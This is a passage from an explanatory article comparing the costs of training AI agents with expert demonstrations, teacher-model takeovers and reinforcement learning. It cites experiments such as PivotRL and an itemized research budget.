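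A model may also learn less from one demonstration than from one RL task. In the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and then 5,000 RL tasks did slightly better on new benchmarks than one trained on 100,000 demonstrations. Each RL task therefore replaced roughly 18 demonstrations. At the prices above, 18 demonstrations from a teacher model would cost $69, much closer to the $96 for RL.

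### Why long tasks favor demonstrations

A task with twice as many steps takes an expert roughly twice as long. Each RL attempt also takes twice as long, but the agent succeeds less often and so needs more attempts.

Suppose the coding task with the $360 demonstration takes 100 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time but can't recover from mistakes. It succeeds in 37% of attempts, so the first success costs about $4 on average. On a similar task with 700 steps, a demonstration costs $2,520, but the agent succeeds only once in about 1,100 attempts. At $10.50 per attempt, the first success costs almost $12,000. A demonstration becomes cheaper than the first success at around 545 steps, where the agent succeeds in one of every 240 attempts.

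That point would be further out if the agent could recover from mistakes or got rewards for intermediate stages. But the calculation still gives a financial reason to start with demonstrations on long tasks.

### Buying a few turns instead of a whole demonstration

Each demonstration from a teacher model costs little, but agents often train on tens of thousands of them. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tests a way to reduce the total cost. A student first trains on some full demonstrations, then works alone up to a random step, where the teacher takes over for a few turns. The final student also trains on those turns, which makes the method a version of DAgger.

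The paper counts what the teacher costs, including output that a filter later rejects:

$$C = p_{\text{in}}(N_{\text{in}} - N_{\text{cache}}) + p_{\text{cache}}N_{\text{cache}} + p_{\text{out}}N_{\text{out}}$$

The teacher reads N_in tokens and writes N_out tokens. N_cache is the number of those input tokens that it processed on the previous turn, and each p is a price per token. An output token typically costs four to five times as much as a new input token, and a cached input token costs about a tenth as much as a new one.

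At these prices, asking the teacher for only one turn is poor value. Suppose the student's history has 20,000 tokens, and each turn adds 500 tokens from the teacher and 1,000 from the computer. If new input costs $1 per million tokens and output costs $5, the first turn costs 2.25 cents, mostly to read the history. The next two cost about 0.6 cents each because most of their input is cached. Three turns cost only 54% more than one.

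The table compares takeovers with the best student trained only on full demonstrations. The costs include the demonstrations that the first student trained on.

| Task | Teacher's turns | Difference in score | Difference in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching Wikipedia | 2 | +0.5 points | −20% |
| Command-line work | 3 | +5.4 points | −83% |
| Household chores in text | 5 | −0.7 points | −26% |

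The first two gains are statistically significant, but the small loss on household chores could be due to chance. The saving on command-line work is large because the takeover method used 1,520 full demonstrations and 760 short continuations, while the sets of full demonstrations contained up to 15,209.

Like DAgger's labels, takeovers cover situations the student actually reached, and several turns give the teacher room to show a repair. On command-line tasks, three-turn takeovers scored 7.8 points higher than one-turn takeovers and cost 11% more. Letting the teacher finish the task added little, probably because the later steps happen in situations that the teacher created and the student seldom reaches.

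Developers can save more by calling the teacher only when the student has failed. This lowered teacher costs by 30% on the search questions and 42% on household chores compared with letting the teacher finish every attempt. Filtering the teacher's work afterward shortens training but doesn't reduce teacher fees.

The paper also compares takeovers with RL on the search questions, starting from the same student. With eight-GPU servers at $20 an hour, one-turn takeovers reached 50.4% accuracy for about $7.40, while two versions of GRPO needed $33 and $42 to pass that score. The comparison covers tasks of at most five turns and doesn't establish which method would do best with a larger budget. The figures also exclude the cost of training the teacher. For the household chores, the teacher was a model the researchers had already trained with RL.

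### Cheaper rewards from old demonstrations

Developers who already own demonstrations can use them to make RL less expensive. *PivotRL* (2026), from Nvidia, does this in four steps:

1. It treats every turn in the recorded trajectories as a possible starting point.
2. The model proposes several actions at each turn, and a verifier checks whether each is acceptable there. An action can pass without matching the expert's text.
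3. It keeps only difficult turns at which some proposals pass and others fail. In tests on two benchmarks, 71% of randomly chosen turns gave no learning signal because all proposals had the same result.
4. It runs GRPO on the remaining turns, scoring one action at a time.

In ordinary RL, an agent may take 50 turns to earn one reward, while step-by-step imitation rewards each turn. On SWE-bench, the method reached the same accuracy as ordinary RL with about a quarter as many turns. Ordinary RL also took 5.5 times as long on the same number of machines. The turn count doesn't include the sampling that selects the turns or the price of the demonstrations.

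Nvidia's researchers also compared it with SFT on identical data, starting from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Benchmark | Original model | SFT | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 44.4% | 58.4% | 63.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 19.1% | 37.4% | 32.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 5.4% | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

SFT remained the better choice for software issues, and it requires no attempts. But it damaged other abilities. Scores on eight unrelated benchmarks fell by an average of 9.8 points after SFT and rose by 0.2 after PivotRL. In the worst case, SFT on terminal work cut the model's score on the 2025 AIME problems from 86.0% to 21.6%. Both methods used the same prompts and trajectories, so this is cleaner evidence about forgetting than comparisons between agents with different training data. If a developer has to restore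 the lost abilities, that work adds to the total effort SFT requires.

PivotRL is close to approval-based training, because an action gets credit only for being acceptable at that step. The objective is therefore still myopic. Training also starts from points in the expert's records, so the model gets no practice in situations that its own earlier mistakes create.

### The bill for 8,577 repairs

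Hu and colleagues published an itemized bill for their work on hidden mistakes in computer use. Some of the entries are estimates.

| Fees for commercial models | Cost |
|---|---|
| Judging agents' attempts (72 batches at $120) | $8,640 |
| Teacher's attempts at repairs (3,350 at $1.41) | $4,720 |
| Running commercial agents in the tests | $2,849 |
| Creating tasks and instructions | $284 |
| **Total** | **$16,493** |

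Judging cost more than everything else combined, so even automatic scoring can be expensive. The researchers also paid ten annotators $100 each per batch of labels and used 9,322 GPU-hours, including 1,152 for fine-tuning.

The teacher's attempts and the task creation cost only 58 cents per finished training example, but the listed costs don't include GPU time for the repairs that the Qwen model attempted itself. The teacher stepped in only after that model had failed 24 times, so 3,350 teacher attempts imply about 80,000 failed Qwen attempts. In the tests, a Qwen attempt took about ten minutes on a server with eight GPUs. At $20 per server-hour, the failures alone would cost about $270,000, or $32 per finished example. The true figure would be lower if the researchers ran several attempts at once on each server. Even $32 is well below Huxiu's price for a record of human behavior.

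### When only one route is open

Sometimes people can show what they want but can't write a reliable test for it. For example, an experienced engineer can write a bug fix that colleagues find easy to maintain, but many clumsier fixes would pass the same tests. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees considered SFT more practical when good trajectories are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. If experts can recognize good work, a developer can pay them to score attempts, at prices like those for the legal memo. If they disagree about what makes work good, the developer may only be able to buy demonstrations.

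A program can check some results that nobody can yet produce, such as a proof of an open conjecture or a sorting routine faster than any known one. Nobody can sell a demonstration of these, and a laboratory with the strongest model in a field has no better model to imitate. RL can still work if the model improves enough on easier tasks to start solving the hard one. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore recommend mixing tasks of different difficulty, for example with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. Developers may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

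A task that the agent never solves might be impossible. For ordinary work, a developer can check by asking a person to solve it without seeing the answer. That check isn't available for an unsolved problem, so the developer may pay for thousands of attempts without knowing whether any could succeed.
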